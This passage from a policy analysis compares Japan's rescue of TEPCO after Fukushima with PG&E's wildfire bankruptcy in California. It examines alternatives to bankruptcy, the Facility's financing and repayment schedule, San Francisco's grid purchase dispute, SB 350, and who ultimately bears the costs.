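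The worry about delay is harder to dismiss. Evacuees needed money in the spring of 2011, and a bankruptcy court would have faced claims that nobody could yet count. But the rescue also needed a special law, to create the Facility. The cabinet adopted the bill on 14 June 2011, and the Diet passed it on 3 August. A law to set up a victims' fund might not have taken longer, and the fund could have made advance payments while the bankruptcy case continued.

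If TEPCO had defaulted, other utilities might well have struggled to borrow. By September 2013 nearly all of Japan's 50 reactors were shut, and shutdowns force utilities to buy large amounts of fuel. Morita argues that investors could tell TEPCO from better-run utilities with newer reactors, so a default need not have spread, but this is probably too confident. The government could have guaranteed the other utilities' new bonds for a while. That would have put public money at risk, but the government would not have had to protect TEPCO's old lenders.

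The sound company would also have been hard to value, because Japan was about to open its electricity market and separate generation from the grid, and nobody knew which reactors would restart. A researcher at the Fujitsu Research Institute told Reuters that bankruptcy would force the government to present a whole energy plan at once. Uncertainty about the company's value could have delayed a sale, but the state could have held the shares until their value became clearer.

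In 2013, policymakers also considered a narrower separation, in which a public agency like Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority would have taken over the damaged plant from TEPCO. Okumura, a former industry ministry official, told Reuters that nobody would accept putting large sums into TEPCO just to protect bondholders and pensioners. Removing the plant without imposing losses on lenders would have had a similar effect.

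### What Japan Airlines proves

Japan had recently let another large company, Japan Airlines, fail. The airline entered court reorganisation in 2010, and the government stepped in to restructure it. Its planes kept flying, as Morita points out, and so did United Airlines' planes during its bankruptcy in the United States. He says TEPCO could likewise have kept supplying power as long as it paid its suppliers in full and its employees enough to stay.

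This refutes the claim that bankruptcy would have cut off Tokyo's electricity. PG&E later provided a closer comparison when it kept supplying power and gas throughout its roughly 17 months in Chapter 11. It also had no trouble borrowing. Greentech Media reported that PG&E raised $5.5 billion to pay for its operations during the bankruptcy, and quoted the bankruptcy scholar Jared Ellias as saying that the size of the loan reflected investors' confidence in the company's future. Such loans are fairly safe, though, because lenders to a company in Chapter 11 can be repaid before its older creditors.

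The comparison with Japan Airlines is weaker on other points. Unlike the airline, TEPCO had damaged reactors to cool and evacuees among its creditors. Its debts were also far larger and still growing. Airline passengers could fly with a competitor if the reorganisation went badly, but households in Tokyo could not choose another electricity supplier in 2011. The Japan Airlines case is therefore good evidence that a court can replace a company's owners without stopping its service, but almost no evidence about how to run a nuclear clean-up or pay disaster victims at the same time.

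### Proposals to break up or buy PG&E

PG&E chose to file for court reorganisation in January 2019, so the alternatives concerned who would own the company afterwards. In early 2019 policymakers considered separating its gas and electricity businesses, reducing it to a company that only runs wires, or splitting it into several publicly owned utilities. Greentech Media found no clear path forward among them. The CPUC was already reviewing whether PG&E needed a new corporate structure to operate safely.

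None of these changes would have reduced the damages PG&E owed. A sale could have raised money for victims, but whoever bought the lines in the hills would have taken on the risk of starting the next fire. Public ownership would not have removed that risk, because California's courts also apply inverse condemnation to city-owned utilities. Ellias warned that the bankruptcy gave no protection against new fires. PG&E could settle the claims from 2017 and 2018 for less than their full value, but it would have to use the same assets to pay in full any claims from a fire in the summer of 2019.

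The proposal with the most political support was a cooperative owned by PG&E's customers. In November 2019 Sam Liccardo, the mayor of San Jose, and 21 other mayors asked the CPUC and Governor Gavin Newsom to consider it. They complained that "Wall Street titans" seeking a quick profit were fighting over the company (KHSU, *22 Mayors Want PG&E to Become a Customer-Owned Co-Op*, 2019). The fight was between PG&E's shareholders and a group of its creditors. A month later Liccardo had the backing of 114 elected leaders, who represented more than 8 million people and, according to YubaNet (2019), a majority of PG&E's customers.

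The cooperative would have kept PG&E's territory as one system and honoured its existing contracts for power and labour. A board would have set prices. Louie (2019) explained in *22 mayors, including San Jose's, pushing to make PG&E customer owned* that the plan was to buy out the shareholders with borrowed money, which customers would repay through their monthly bills. But Liccardo did not say how the governments would finance the takeover. A consultant for the group said only that bonds would cover much of the cost, according to ABI.

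Before a court approves a Chapter 11 plan, it has to see where the money will come from. PG&E's shareholders and creditors had large investors behind their plans. The mayors had no comparable backing, which was a serious weakness. They also had little time to find it, because PG&E had to leave bankruptcy by the end of June 2020 to take part in the state's new Wildfire Fund. The court eventually approved a plan that left shareholders with part of the company.

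### A standby successor under SB 350

Newsom had said that PG&E must come out of bankruptcy as "a completely re-imagined company", and the officials behind the cooperative quoted him to the CPUC in the City of Arcata's *Sign On Letter to CA Public Utilities Commission re PGE Bankruptcy* (2019). Newsom settled for a private company that committed to change its structure and improve safety. On 30 June 2020 he signed Senate Bill 350, which would let the state replace the company if it broke those commitments.

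SB 350 provides two ways to remove PG&E's management. If the CPUC finds after a set procedure that PG&E needs a receiver, it can ask a court to appoint one to take charge of the company's property and operate its electricity and gas systems, according to CARB's *Senate Bill 350 (Hill, Jerry), Pacific Gas and Electric Receivership* (2020). The state can also create a nonprofit corporation, Golden State Energy, to acquire PG&E. It can issue bonds and use eminent domain, the government's power to buy property without the owner's consent.

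The state can use these powers only if PG&E fails to comply with the terms of its reorganisation plan, according to California Eminent Domain Report's *California Adopts Statutory Backstop Legislation as PG&E Emerges from Bankruptcy*. Deciding that a public utility would be cheaper or safer would not be enough. Jerry Hill, the state senator who wrote the law, presented it as a safeguard: "SB 350 isn't a bill we want, but it is a bill we need," he said in Lake County News' *Governor signs bill giving state protection that PG&E will be transformed*.

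PG&E's workers did not want it either. Their union, IBEW 1245, wrote in *Just the facts SB 350 Hill Golden State Energy Act* (2020) that its "most urgent desire" was for the law never to take effect. The union described SB 350 as a way to keep pressure on management, and the state has so far used it only for that. A paper for the Berkeley City Council (2025) went further, calling the law a critical first step in planning to replace companies such as PG&E.

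A threat to replace a company works only if the company believes the state can carry it out. SB 350 helps by providing a successor, Golden State Energy, so California would not have to design one in the middle of a crisis. But Golden State Energy would have to pay for PG&E if it took the company by eminent domain, and San Francisco has spent seven years trying to establish the price of a small part of the network.

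### San Francisco's attempt to buy its grid

In 2019, San Francisco offered $2.5 billion for PG&E's wires in the city. PG&E's chief executive, Bill Johnson, rejected the offer on 7 October, saying that it significantly undervalued the assets and that PG&E did not need to sell businesses to get out of bankruptcy, according to Bloomberg's *PG&E Rejects San Francisco's $2.5 Billion Bid to Buy Assets* (2019). The city repeated the offer in 2020, and PG&E rejected it again.

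In July 2021 the city asked the CPUC to set a fair price. PG&E asked the CPUC to decline the case, then in 2022 and 2023 to dismiss or suspend it. All three requests were still pending in the autumn of 2025, according to the CPUC's draft *Decision Establishing Methods and Standards for Just Compensation and Valuation* (2025). The CPUC adopted standards for the valuation on 30 October 2025.

The draft says that the purchase should neither enrich nor impoverish PG&E's investors and should leave its remaining customers no worse off. CPUC staff had proposed this formula:

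price = value of the assets taken + business severance damages + cost of physical separation

Business severance damages compensate PG&E for the value lost by the rest of its business. San Francisco is densely populated, so its customers may pay more than it costs to serve them, which helps pay for rural lines. If the city leaves, other customers may have to make up that money. According to the draft, PG&E may be entitled to severance damages. San Francisco argues that PG&E has yet to prove any and that losing the city's assets could bring offsetting benefits.

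In April 2026 the city's experts put the value of the assets at about $3.4 billion. PG&E (2026) replied that its grid was not for sale and that a takeover would raise San Francisco's electricity prices for decades. The city's planning commission approved an environmental report on the purchase in July. PG&E gave its own valuation on 20 October, which KQED's *San Francisco's Breakup With PG&E Could Cost $22.5 Billion, Utility Tells State* broke down:

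| | PG&E | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $13.9 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Business severance damages | $7.6 billion | Not included |
| Physical separation | $1.0 billion | Not included |
| Total | $22.5 billion | |

City attorney David Chiu called PG&E's expected price "absurdly inflated" (Barmann, *Tuesday Morning Topline*, 2026). The fair comparison is between the two figures for assets, which differ by a factor of four. Part of the gap comes from how old equipment is valued. The City and County of San Francisco's *Combined Public Direct Testimony of CCSF Experts* (2023) estimated that building the same electrical system new would cost $10.4 billion. An appraiser who subtracts a great deal for age will value it well below that, but counting the future income from a captive market can produce a higher figure. PG&E's figure also includes real estate, but a price above the cost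 of a new system still needs a good explanation.

Whether the purchase would save money depends on the price. San Francisco plans to borrow the money and repay it through electricity bills, and it expects to save by not paying dividends or corporate taxes, according to SFPUC's *San Francisco Completes Major Step as it Explores Public Power Expansion* (2026). If the city borrowed for 30 years at 5 percent, it would repay about $220 million a year at its own valuation and nearly $1.5 billion at PG&E's. Customers would stop paying PG&E for the wires, but the savings on dividends and taxes would be unlikely to cover the higher repayment.

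The CPUC has not chosen between the figures, and the city has not decided to buy. The South San Joaquin Irrigation District, a public agency in California's Central Valley, has also faced long delays. Its eminent domain case against PG&E has been in court since 2016, and the question of the property's value had still not gone to trial when the CPUC considered the matter in late 2025.

The bankruptcy was a much better time to buy. In January 2019 all of PG&E's shares were worth $4.2 billion, less than a fifth of what PG&E now asks for one city's grid. The company was not simply a bargain, because a buyer would also have taken on its debts, including the wildfire claims. Public buyers had the strongest bargaining position when PG&E's future was most uncertain, but few governments wanted an unknown fire liability then.

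### Necessity, investors and politics

The need to keep the power on explains why neither government chose liquidation, but not why Japan spared TEPCO's lenders or why California left PG&E in private hands. The argument was stronger for Japan in the spring of 2011, when the continuing emergency at Fukushima gave the government good reason to avoid any upheaval at TEPCO. That reason weakened as the plant became more stable. But in September 2013, after leaks of contaminated water revived calls for TEPCO's bankruptcy, Reuters found little support for it in the ruling party.

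There is good evidence that the Japanese rescue protected investors. TEPCO's share price began to recover around 9 June 2011, when the cabinet looked likely to adopt the rescue bill, and the shares of other utilities fell because the bill required them to contribute. Protecting investors was probably also part of the purpose, since officials openly worried about the bond market. Banks had also lent to TEPCO in March with the ministry's encouragement, and if the government had then let them lose the money, it could hardly have asked them to lend again in the next crisis.

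The law was a bigger obstacle in California. Eminent domain requires the public to pay owners what their property is worth, and in the San Francisco case the CPUC has made protecting investors an explicit principle. Bankruptcy could have removed PG&E's shareholders without paying them, but only if the company's debts clearly exceeded its value, which was uncertain.

Morita gives more weight to political influence. He says that financial institutions and TEPCO both lobbied for the rescue, and that TEPCO's employees could reach the governing Democratic Party of Japan through the national trade union confederation. Many individual shareholders were older people who relied on TEPCO's dividends and were likely to vote. Once the government had committed to a rescue, the banks could resist its requests to write off loans by threatening to stop lending.

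This account is plausible, but it relies heavily on inferring that those who gained from the rescue brought it about. It also does not easily explain what followed. In late 2011 the government began to discuss temporary nationalisation, which TEPCO and the banks opposed, and in July 2012 the Facility took a controlling stake. Morita himself attributes the change to public anger, which made it harder for ministers to do what lenders wanted.

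The wish to keep the liability off the state's books probably influenced governments more than any of these groups did. Japan's finance ministry opposed nationalising TEPCO because ownership might make the state responsible for the damaged reactors and for further compensation. Two years later, Yamamoto gave much the same reason for opposing bankruptcy. Rescue kept the debt in TEPCO's name and spread the payments over many years, though critics said from the start that the public would end up paying. The same concern may have discouraged a public takeover of PG&E, because the new owner would have been responsible for every later fire.

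### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai said a firm has a "soft budget constraint" when it expects to be rescued if its costs exceed its income. He developed the idea to explain socialist economies, where state-owned firms kept wasting money because the state always covered their losses. Morita applies the idea to TEPCO's lenders. If the government will always rescue a power company, its bondholders have no reason to check whether it is well run, and they charge a careless company no more interest than a careful one.

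A government could try to prevent this by promising never to rescue anyone, but lenders would not believe the promise. Suppose a utility's collapse would cost the public ¥6 trillion and a rescue ¥4 trillion. Lenders who believed the promise would demand precautions before a disaster. Once a disaster has happened, it is too late for precautions, and keeping the promise would cost ¥2 trillion more than breaking it, so the government breaks it. Lenders can predict this, so they never demand the precautions.

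Keeping the promise after the disaster would still serve as a warning to other companies, but that benefit is uncertain and would come years later, while the evacuees and the bond market need attention now. Morita notes that Japanese civil servants change jobs every two or three years, which gives them little reason to accept a large cost today for better-run utilities later.

A promise not to rescue a utility becomes believable if the government makes collapse cheaper than rescue before anything goes wrong. In the example, it would have to bring the cost of collapse below ¥4 trillion. A law requiring that victims be paid before lenders would help, because the government would no longer have to save the lenders to protect the victims. Having a successor ready to take over the network would also help. SB 350 is an attempt to provide one, but a weak one as long as nobody knows what the state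 would have to pay for PG&E.

The soft budget constraint describes the position of lenders better than that of shareholders. PG&E's market value fell by about 90 percent between September 2017 and January 2019, and TEPCO's shareholders also lost most of their money, so the owners of both companies had good reason to fear a disaster even if they expected the company to survive it. But in September 2013, while politicians in Tokyo called TEPCO bankrupt in all but name, its bonds due that year traded close to their full value.

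## How Japan financed TEPCO's survival

Once Japan had decided against bankruptcy, TEPCO needed trillions of yen to compensate victims and could not raise the money. In September 2011 the government set up the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (the Facility), which gives TEPCO the money for compensation. The state recovers that money over several decades from Japan's nuclear operators and from the sale of TEPCO shares. By March 2026 the state had paid out ¥11.5 trillion through the Facility and recovered less than a third of it.

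### From the state to the victims

Japan's Board of Audit, which checks the government's accounts, sent the cabinet its findings on the arrangement on 5 November 2026. The newspaper 日本時事新聞, in *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026), reported them in detail. The money moves in five steps:

1. The state gives the Facility special bonds up to a ceiling, now ¥15.4 trillion. No cash changes hands at this point. The bonds work like a chequebook with a limit, because the Facility can exchange them for cash whenever it needs to.
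2. TEPCO estimates the compensation it will owe. It and the Facility write the figure into a special business plan, which ministers must approve.
3. The Facility cashes bonds as TEPCO needs the money. To pay, the state borrows from financial institutions for one year at a time.
4. The Facility passes the cash to TEPCO, which pays the claimants.
5. Japan's nuclear operators pay yearly contributions to the Facility, and the Facility hands its profit to the treasury.

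TEPCO still relies on these payments. TEPCO (2026) announced new ones in August, September and October 2026.

TEPCO books the aid as income, not as a loan, and this income offsets the compensation it books as a cost. TEPCO will pay contributions for decades, but the Facility sets them one year at a time, so the accounts show only the current year's payment. This accounting keeps TEPCO solvent on paper. The fifth special business plan, *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), which the Facility and TEPCO wrote together, forecast net assets of ¥1.54 trillion for March 2026, slightly less than TEPCO had in March 2011. The state still has to recover ¥7.92 trillion. If TEPCO had to record even a quarter of that as a debt, it would owe more than it owns.

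The arrangement also let the bill grow without causing a new crisis each time. TEPCO counts only the compensation it can estimate with reasonable certainty. In its first application, in October 2011, it estimated the damages at ¥1 trillion, although the government already expected ¥4.5 trillion. By January 2026, TEPCO had submitted 24 estimates, each higher than the one before.

| Date | TEPCO's estimate of compensation |
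|---|---|
| October 2011 | ¥1.0 trillion |
| December 2013 | ¥4.9 trillion |
| December 2016 | ¥8.4 trillion |
| March 2020 | ¥11.9 trillion |
| January 2026 | ¥13.7 trillion |
| March 2026 | ¥13.8 trillion |

Some of the growth came from wider eligibility and some from new damage. In December 2022, after victims had won group lawsuits, a government panel broadened its guidelines on compensation for mental suffering, which TEPCO estimated would cost ¥385 billion. After TEPCO began releasing treated radioactive water into the sea in August 2023, some countries restricted Japanese seafood, and by March 2026 TEPCO had paid more than ¥90 billion to businesses that lost sales. About half of a ¥177 billion increase in aid in March 2025 was for decontamination, according to TEPCO's *特別事業計画の変更の概要*, a summary of changes to the previous plan. The Board of Audit expects the estimate to keep rising.

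By March 2026, TEPCO had paid ¥7.94 trillion to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and ¥3.74 trillion for decontamination and the storage of contaminated soil, which the state and local governments carried out and billed to TEPCO. So almost a third of the ¥11.68 trillion total was a public loan that TEPCO used to reimburse public bodies. The money goes through TEPCO so that the company remains formally responsible for the clean-up and the nuclear industry is liable for repaying the money. As a result, the total overstates what victims received.

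### The ¥1 trillion share purchase

TEPCO could not use its compensation aid to buy fuel or repay old bonds, so in July 2012 the Facility bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares. The shares gave the Facility more than half of the votes. It can convert them to hold more than two-thirds, which under Japanese company law is enough to approve a merger or rewrite the company's articles without other shareholders' support. A separate contract requires TEPCO to get the Facility's consent before any reorganisation.

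Two of the Board's calculations show how many shares the Facility holds. If it sold them at an average of ¥1,500, it would gain ¥4 trillion. At ¥614.9, the average price in fiscal 2025 (the year to March 2026), it would gain ¥1.0496 trillion. A difference of ¥885.1 in the price therefore changes the gain by ¥2.9504 trillion:

number of shares = ¥2.9504 trillion ÷ ¥885.1 ≈ 3.33 billion

A gain of ¥4 trillion on 3.33 billion shares is ¥1,200 a share, so each one cost the Facility about ¥300. Multiplied together, the number and the cost come to ¥1 trillion, the sum it invested in 2012. (Both figures count the Facility's holding as ordinary shares. It actually holds preferred shares, which it can convert.)

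The same method shows how much the purchase diluted the old shareholders. According to the fifth plan, TEPCO's market value would have to reach ¥7.5 trillion for the state to make its ¥4 trillion. At ¥1,500 a share, that implies about 5 billion shares in all. Once the Facility converts its holding, the other shareholders will own roughly a third of a company they used to own outright.

The existing shareholders kept that third because the Facility bought new shares from TEPCO without cancelling the old ones. To cancel the old shares without compensation, the government would in practice have needed a court reorganisation, and the aid kept TEPCO out of court. The government also came to rely on selling its own shares at a profit, which is much easier if the company is listed and other investors want to own it.

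Lenders did better because the Facility paid the victims, so TEPCO could use its income from electricity to repay bonds and loans as they fell due. Banks also had to believe that TEPCO would keep earning enough to pay them. DeWit (2013), in *In the Dark With Tepco*, writes that the share purchase was based on the assumption that TEPCO would restart reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in March 2013, and that this promise encouraged the banks to keep lending. The first restart came almost 13 years after that date, but the banks kept refinancing TEPCO's loans, and the company has since returned to the bond market. The fifth plan calls for all of TEPCO's banks to keep refinancing until March 2027 and for the main ones to lend more, but not for any of them to write off debt.

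DeWit also reports the economist Masaru Kaneko's view that Japan's utilities had come to resemble the "zombie" firms of the 1990s, which banks kept alive with new credit while the firms' losses grew. The comparison fits TEPCO's lenders, who never had to recognise a loss, but it does not explain the growth in compensation. That growth reflected how much damage people had suffered and what courts and government panels decided they should receive, so a new owner would have faced most of it too.

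### Recovering the money

The Facility's payments to the treasury come from four sources:

money recovered = general contributions + TEPCO's special contribution + state money for soil storage + profit on TEPCO's shares

All nuclear operators pay the general contribution, which has totalled ¥194.6 billion a year since fiscal 2021. TEPCO's share is ¥67.5 billion. Only TEPCO pays the special contribution, which depends on its financial results. The Facility asked for nothing for fiscal 2022, when high fuel prices caused a loss, then ¥230 billion for fiscal 2023, ¥70 billion for fiscal 2024 and ¥40 billion for fiscal 2025.

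The government plans to use contributions to cover payments to victims, now estimated at ¥9.2 trillion, and the profit on the shares to cover ¥4 trillion of decontamination. The state itself pays the remaining ¥2.2 trillion or so of the ¥15.4 trillion, which is for storing contaminated soil. Counting this last amount as recovered is generous, because the state is moving it from one public account to another.

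The Board calculated when the state would get back the full ¥15.4 trillion. Its target case follows the fifth plan, with the special contribution doubling from ¥50 billion a year from fiscal 2033 and the shares selling for ¥1,500. The other cases keep the contribution, the share price or both at current levels. The last column, which is not part of the Board's calculation, multiplies the extra years by the ¥127.1 billion that operators other than TEPCO now pay each year.

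| | Recovery ends (fiscal year) | TEPCO's total contributions | Extra cost to other operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on target | 2050 | ¥5.1 trillion | – |
| Special contribution stays at ¥40 billion | 2054 | ¥4.5 trillion | ¥0.5 trillion |
| Share price stays at ¥614.9 | 2059 | ¥6.6 trillion | ¥1.1 trillion |
| Both stay at current levels | 2065 | ¥5.6 trillion | ¥1.9 trillion |

If nothing improves, the state will wait 15 more years to be repaid. TEPCO will pay only ¥0.5 trillion more than in the target case, while the other operators' payments will rise by almost four times as much. If the special contribution alone stays low, TEPCO will pay ¥0.6 trillion less than planned, and the other operators will make up much of the difference. The other operators therefore carry much of the risk that TEPCO performs badly, although they did not have the accident.

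The share price matters so much because the expected ¥4 trillion profit from selling shares is more than a quarter of the total the state has to recover. The Facility has not yet sold any shares. The fifth plan repeats the ¥4 trillion target but acknowledges that there is no foreseeable way to reach it.

The plan's own forecasts support that admission. It assumes investors will value TEPCO at 17 times its yearly profit, so a market value of ¥7.5 trillion requires a profit of about ¥450 billion. The highest profit in its ten-year forecast is ¥300 billion, in the year to March 2035. If TEPCO met that forecast, it would be worth ¥5.1 trillion, or about ¥1,020 a share, and the Facility would gain ¥2.4 trillion. That is much better than today but still ¥1.6 trillion short.

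### Interest

The calculations behind the recovery dates all leave out interest. The state borrows the money, provides it to the Facility interest-free, and pays the interest on its own borrowing from general taxation. This cost almost nothing while the Bank of Japan kept interest rates below zero. The state's total interest bill from fiscal 2011 to 2025 was ¥50.8 billion.

The Bank of Japan changed its policy in March 2024. At the average rate of March 2026, 1.287 percent, interest on the outstanding ¥7.92 trillion would come to ¥101.9 billion a year. That is twice what the state had paid in total over the first 15 years and two and a half times TEPCO's latest special contribution. The state put another ¥71.5 billion into its interest fund in April 2026, but the Board calculated that the fund would be empty by June 2027.

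As a rough guide, if the debt fell evenly to zero and the rate stayed the same, interest would add about ¥1.3 trillion by 2050 or ¥2 trillion by 2065. The true figure would probably be higher, because the Facility still has almost ¥4 trillion of bonds to cash and the profit on the shares may come late. The loan carried almost no interest when Japan set it up, but Japan renews it every year and so has no protection against higher rates.

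### Decommissioning

TEPCO pays separately for dismantling the plant, a cost not included in the ¥15.4 trillion. Each year it deposits a sum in a reserve at the Facility, then withdraws money under a spending plan that the two write together and a minister approves. This keeps TEPCO from spending the money on other needs and gives the Facility a say in how it is spent.

In 2016 a government committee put the cost at ¥8 trillion. TEPCO had spent about ¥2.1 trillion by September 2025. By then it had also concluded that preparations alone for removing the melted fuel from Unit 3 would take 12 to 15 years. It booked a further ¥903 billion for this work, which caused a large loss for the year. The fifth plan put the money spent and expected so far at ¥5.4 trillion. By November 2026 the Board's figure was at least ¥5.83 trillion.

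That leaves only a little over ¥2 trillion of the 2016 estimate, and TEPCO has yet to work out the cost of removing most of the fuel. The ¥5.4 trillion also includes about ¥1 trillion for equipment at Unit 3, priced in fiscal 2019 and not adjusted for inflation since. The Board warned that decommissioning could cost considerably more than planned (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima*), which seems more likely than not. The compensation ceiling and the old decommissioning estimate already add up to ¥23.4 trillion.

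### Who bears the cost

TEPCO's customers pay through their electricity bills, and people around Tokyo who buy electricity from a rival still bear some of the cost because they pay TEPCO's grid company for delivery. The grid company aims to set aside about ¥120 billion a year for decommissioning by making savings. If there were no plant to dismantle, at least some of those savings could have gone towards lower delivery charges.

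Customers elsewhere in Japan pay because their utilities treat the general contribution as a cost of doing business. There is a reasonable case for this, since the Facility would also help another operator after an accident, so the contributions resemble premiums for mutual insurance. But insurers normally collect premiums before the accident, and the other companies joined this scheme after its largest claim had arisen. The Board's figures show that they could be paying for that claim until 2065.

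Taxpayers pay the interest and the cost of storing soil, and they bear the remaining risk. If TEPCO's shares never reach ¥1,500, the main legal remedies are to collect contributions for longer or to use more public money.

TEPCO's bondholders and banks have so far lost nothing. Its shareholders lost a great deal, though they would probably have lost everything in a bankruptcy. They have received no dividend since the accident, and the fifth plan would dilute their holdings further when the Facility converts and sells its shares.

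Victims bore some of the burden through delayed payments. The extra compensation for mental suffering did not begin until April 2023, 12 years after the accident. By March 2026, about 1.37 million of an estimated 1.48 million people had received it. TEPCO had been unable to send forms to about 60,000 others, mostly because it did not know where they lived. The Board also found that TEPCO had deducted ¥433 million of government subsidies from payments to businesses hurt by the water release, although the economy ministry had said the subsidies were not meant to make up for losses. TEPCO later accepted that the deductions were unnecessary.

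The rescue got very large sums to victims, which was its main justification, but those who wanted more than TEPCO offered often had to spend years in court. One group of evacuees settled with the company in August 2026, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026), more than four years after the Supreme Court had ruled out holding the state liable. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that in October a court again ordered TEPCO to pay damages. More than 22,600 people were still living away from home in May 2026, most of them outside Fukushima prefecture.

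### The state as owner, creditor and policymaker

The Japanese state has three conflicting interests in TEPCO. As a creditor, it wants high contributions now. As an owner, it wants a high share price, and therefore high profits. As an energy policymaker, it wants TEPCO to build power lines, keep electricity affordable and run nuclear reactors.

Raising TEPCO's special contribution would reduce the value of the government's shares in the company. If the Facility permanently raised the contribution from ¥40 billion to ¥100 billion a year, TEPCO's annual pre-tax profit would fall by ¥60 billion. At 17 times profit, its market value would fall by about ¥1 trillion, and the Facility's two-thirds stake would lose about ¥0.7 trillion. The higher payments would take more than 11 years to make up for that loss. As long as the government hopes to sell its shares for ¥1,500 each, it has a reason to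 keep the annual contribution low.

The special contribution has ranged from nothing to ¥230 billion. For fiscal 2024 the Facility set it at ¥60 billion, then raised it to ¥70 billion a month later. The Board asked the Facility to explain its reasons when it does not require a contribution. This is sensible, because other operators and taxpayers bear the cost when the Facility asks TEPCO for less. But the ¥230 billion for fiscal 2023 suggests that the Facility will collect a large sum when TEPCO can afford it.

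The state's stake in TEPCO also gives it a financial reason to want the company's reactors running. The fifth plan estimates that one large reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa improves TEPCO's yearly result by about ¥100 billion. By the same arithmetic, and ignoring tax, that would add about ¥1.1 trillion to the value of the Facility's shares. The economy ministry, which leads TEPCO's reconstruction, is also in charge of energy policy, and its officials would want the reactors to run in any case. The nuclear safety regulator is a separate body, which reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

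A private owner would also have had conflicts of interest, probably worse ones for Fukushima, because it would have wanted dividends. The state can put the clean-up first, but people outside the government cannot easily tell which of its interests decided a particular question.

### The fifth special business plan

Ministers approved the fifth special business plan on 26 January 2026. It keeps the policy of earlier plans, under which the state stays involved in Fukushima for the long term while the rest of TEPCO becomes independent as soon as possible. Fifteen years after the accident, the rest of TEPCO is still not independent. The plan concludes that the Facility must keep its voting majority and continue to send staff to TEPCO.

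According to the plan, TEPCO is supposed to find about ¥500 billion a year for Fukushima, with ¥300 billion for decommissioning and ¥200 billion for compensation. It averaged ¥427 billion from fiscal 2017 to 2024, a respectable result for a company with no working reactors. But TEPCO has also spent more cash than it brought in every year since fiscal 2018. Competitors have taken customers, while wages, materials and investment in the grid and nuclear safety have become more expensive. The plan forecasts that TEPCO's cash will fall from ¥853 billion in March 2025 to ¥314 billion in March 2028, less than it had just before the accident.

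TEPCO's earlier plans relied on the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant for profit, but according to the fifth plan, even two working reactors there would not fundamentally improve the company's finances.

TEPCO promises to cut costs by ¥3.1 trillion over ten years, sell about ¥200 billion of assets within three years and bring in more cash than it spends from fiscal 2028. The ¥3.1 trillion is measured against TEPCO's plans from before the accident and includes an adjustment for inflation. The saving is only about ¥1.2 trillion by the method used in earlier plans.

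Since savings will not pay for growth, the plan calls for TEPCO to find outside partners. The model is JERA, which TEPCO and another utility, Chubu Electric, set up in 2015. JERA took over their fuel and thermal power businesses, and TEPCO has not managed another alliance on that scale since. Under the plan, partners may own more or less than half of a joint company, but any deal must leave Fukushima with enough money and staff and make it more likely that the state recovers everything it is owed. If reform stalls, the Facility may consider converting its shares, which would dilute the other shareholders.

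### The partner talks of 2026

By the summer, five candidates had emerged to provide outside capital to TEPCO. FACTA's *東電「外部資本注入」* (2026) named them as SoftBank, Japan Industrial Partners, KKR, Blackstone and an investment firm affiliated with BlackRock. The magazine reported that the economy ministry appeared to favour Japan Industrial Partners, a domestic investment fund, but already saw problems with that plan.

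TEPCO is considering a new holding company for its non-nuclear businesses, in which outside firms could own more than 50 percent, according to *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz*. The proposal became public on 4 December 2026. The state might receive a "golden share", which would let it veto important decisions such as selling assets. TEPCO has shown the candidates a strategy that calls for about ¥10 trillion of investment by fiscal 2035, partly to supply data centres. The plans are still under discussion, and none of the candidates has agreed to them.

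TEPCO also plans to combine its Fukushima decommissioning, compensation and reconstruction units, possibly from April 2027, according to Japan Today's *TEPCO to integrate Fukushima nuclear decommissioning, compensation units*. Together the two changes would separate the profitable businesses from the disaster, as Morita's bankruptcy plan would have done. But his plan would have made lenders share the losses first. Instead, they have had 15 years to collect what TEPCO owed them at the time of the accident.

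### What would back the Fukushima debts

Every TEPCO business now helps pay for Fukushima. If outsiders bought a majority of a new company holding the non-nuclear businesses, TEPCO would keep a minority stake in it, along with the damaged plant and its other nuclear plants.

If the businesses now provide the whole ¥500 billion a year and TEPCO keeps 49 percent of them, it would receive ¥245 billion, assuming the new company divides its payouts by ownership. Two working reactors might add ¥200 billion, leaving TEPCO ¥55 billion short. For the minority stake to bring in ¥500 billion by itself, the new company would have to pay out slightly more than twice as much as before.

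The investment might achieve that growth, but the partners will want most of their money to go into power lines and power stations. If they buy part of TEPCO's own stake, TEPCO receives cash that it could put towards Fukushima, whereas if the new company issues shares to them, the cash stays in that company.

TEPCO could protect the clean-up by making the new company pay a fixed sum for Fukushima before any dividends. The partners would then offer less for their stake, because they would be taking on part of the debt. Under the fifth plan, ministers must be able to enforce the special business plan on a joint company whatever TEPCO's stake in it. But the fifth plan also cites JERA as an example, and the Facility gave up some of its control over JERA so that the company could make its own decisions. The state could use a golden share to stop the partners from selling the grid, but not to make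 the company profitable or to collect money from it.

The other nuclear operators would still owe their general contributions, so the compensation debt has some backing that does not depend on TEPCO. Decommissioning has no such second source. Under the fifth plan, which states no limit on this help, the Facility will assist with decommissioning if TEPCO runs into difficulty and applies, after the required procedures.

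## How PG&E passed through bankruptcy and what its victims received

PG&E filed for Chapter 11 on 29 January 2019 and emerged on 1 July 2020. California put no state money into the claims from the company's fires of 2015 to 2018, so whatever the victims received had to come from PG&E, its lenders or new investors. The bankruptcy was largely a negotiation over who would give up how much. Nobody had to decide which of TEPCO's creditors would lose, because Japan had supplied that company with enough money to pay everyone.

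### What the filing froze

The filing suspended PG&E's existing debts for 17 months, including billions of dollars in fire claims, according to SFBay's *Judge approves PG&E bankruptcy exit plan with $25 billion payout* (2020). Bondholders could not demand repayment, and fire victims could not take their lawsuits to trial without the bankruptcy judge's permission. PG&E still had to pay for anything it bought after filing. The suspended claims came from the Butte Fire of 2015, the North Bay fires and the Camp Fire, so some victims had already waited more than three years when PG&E filed.

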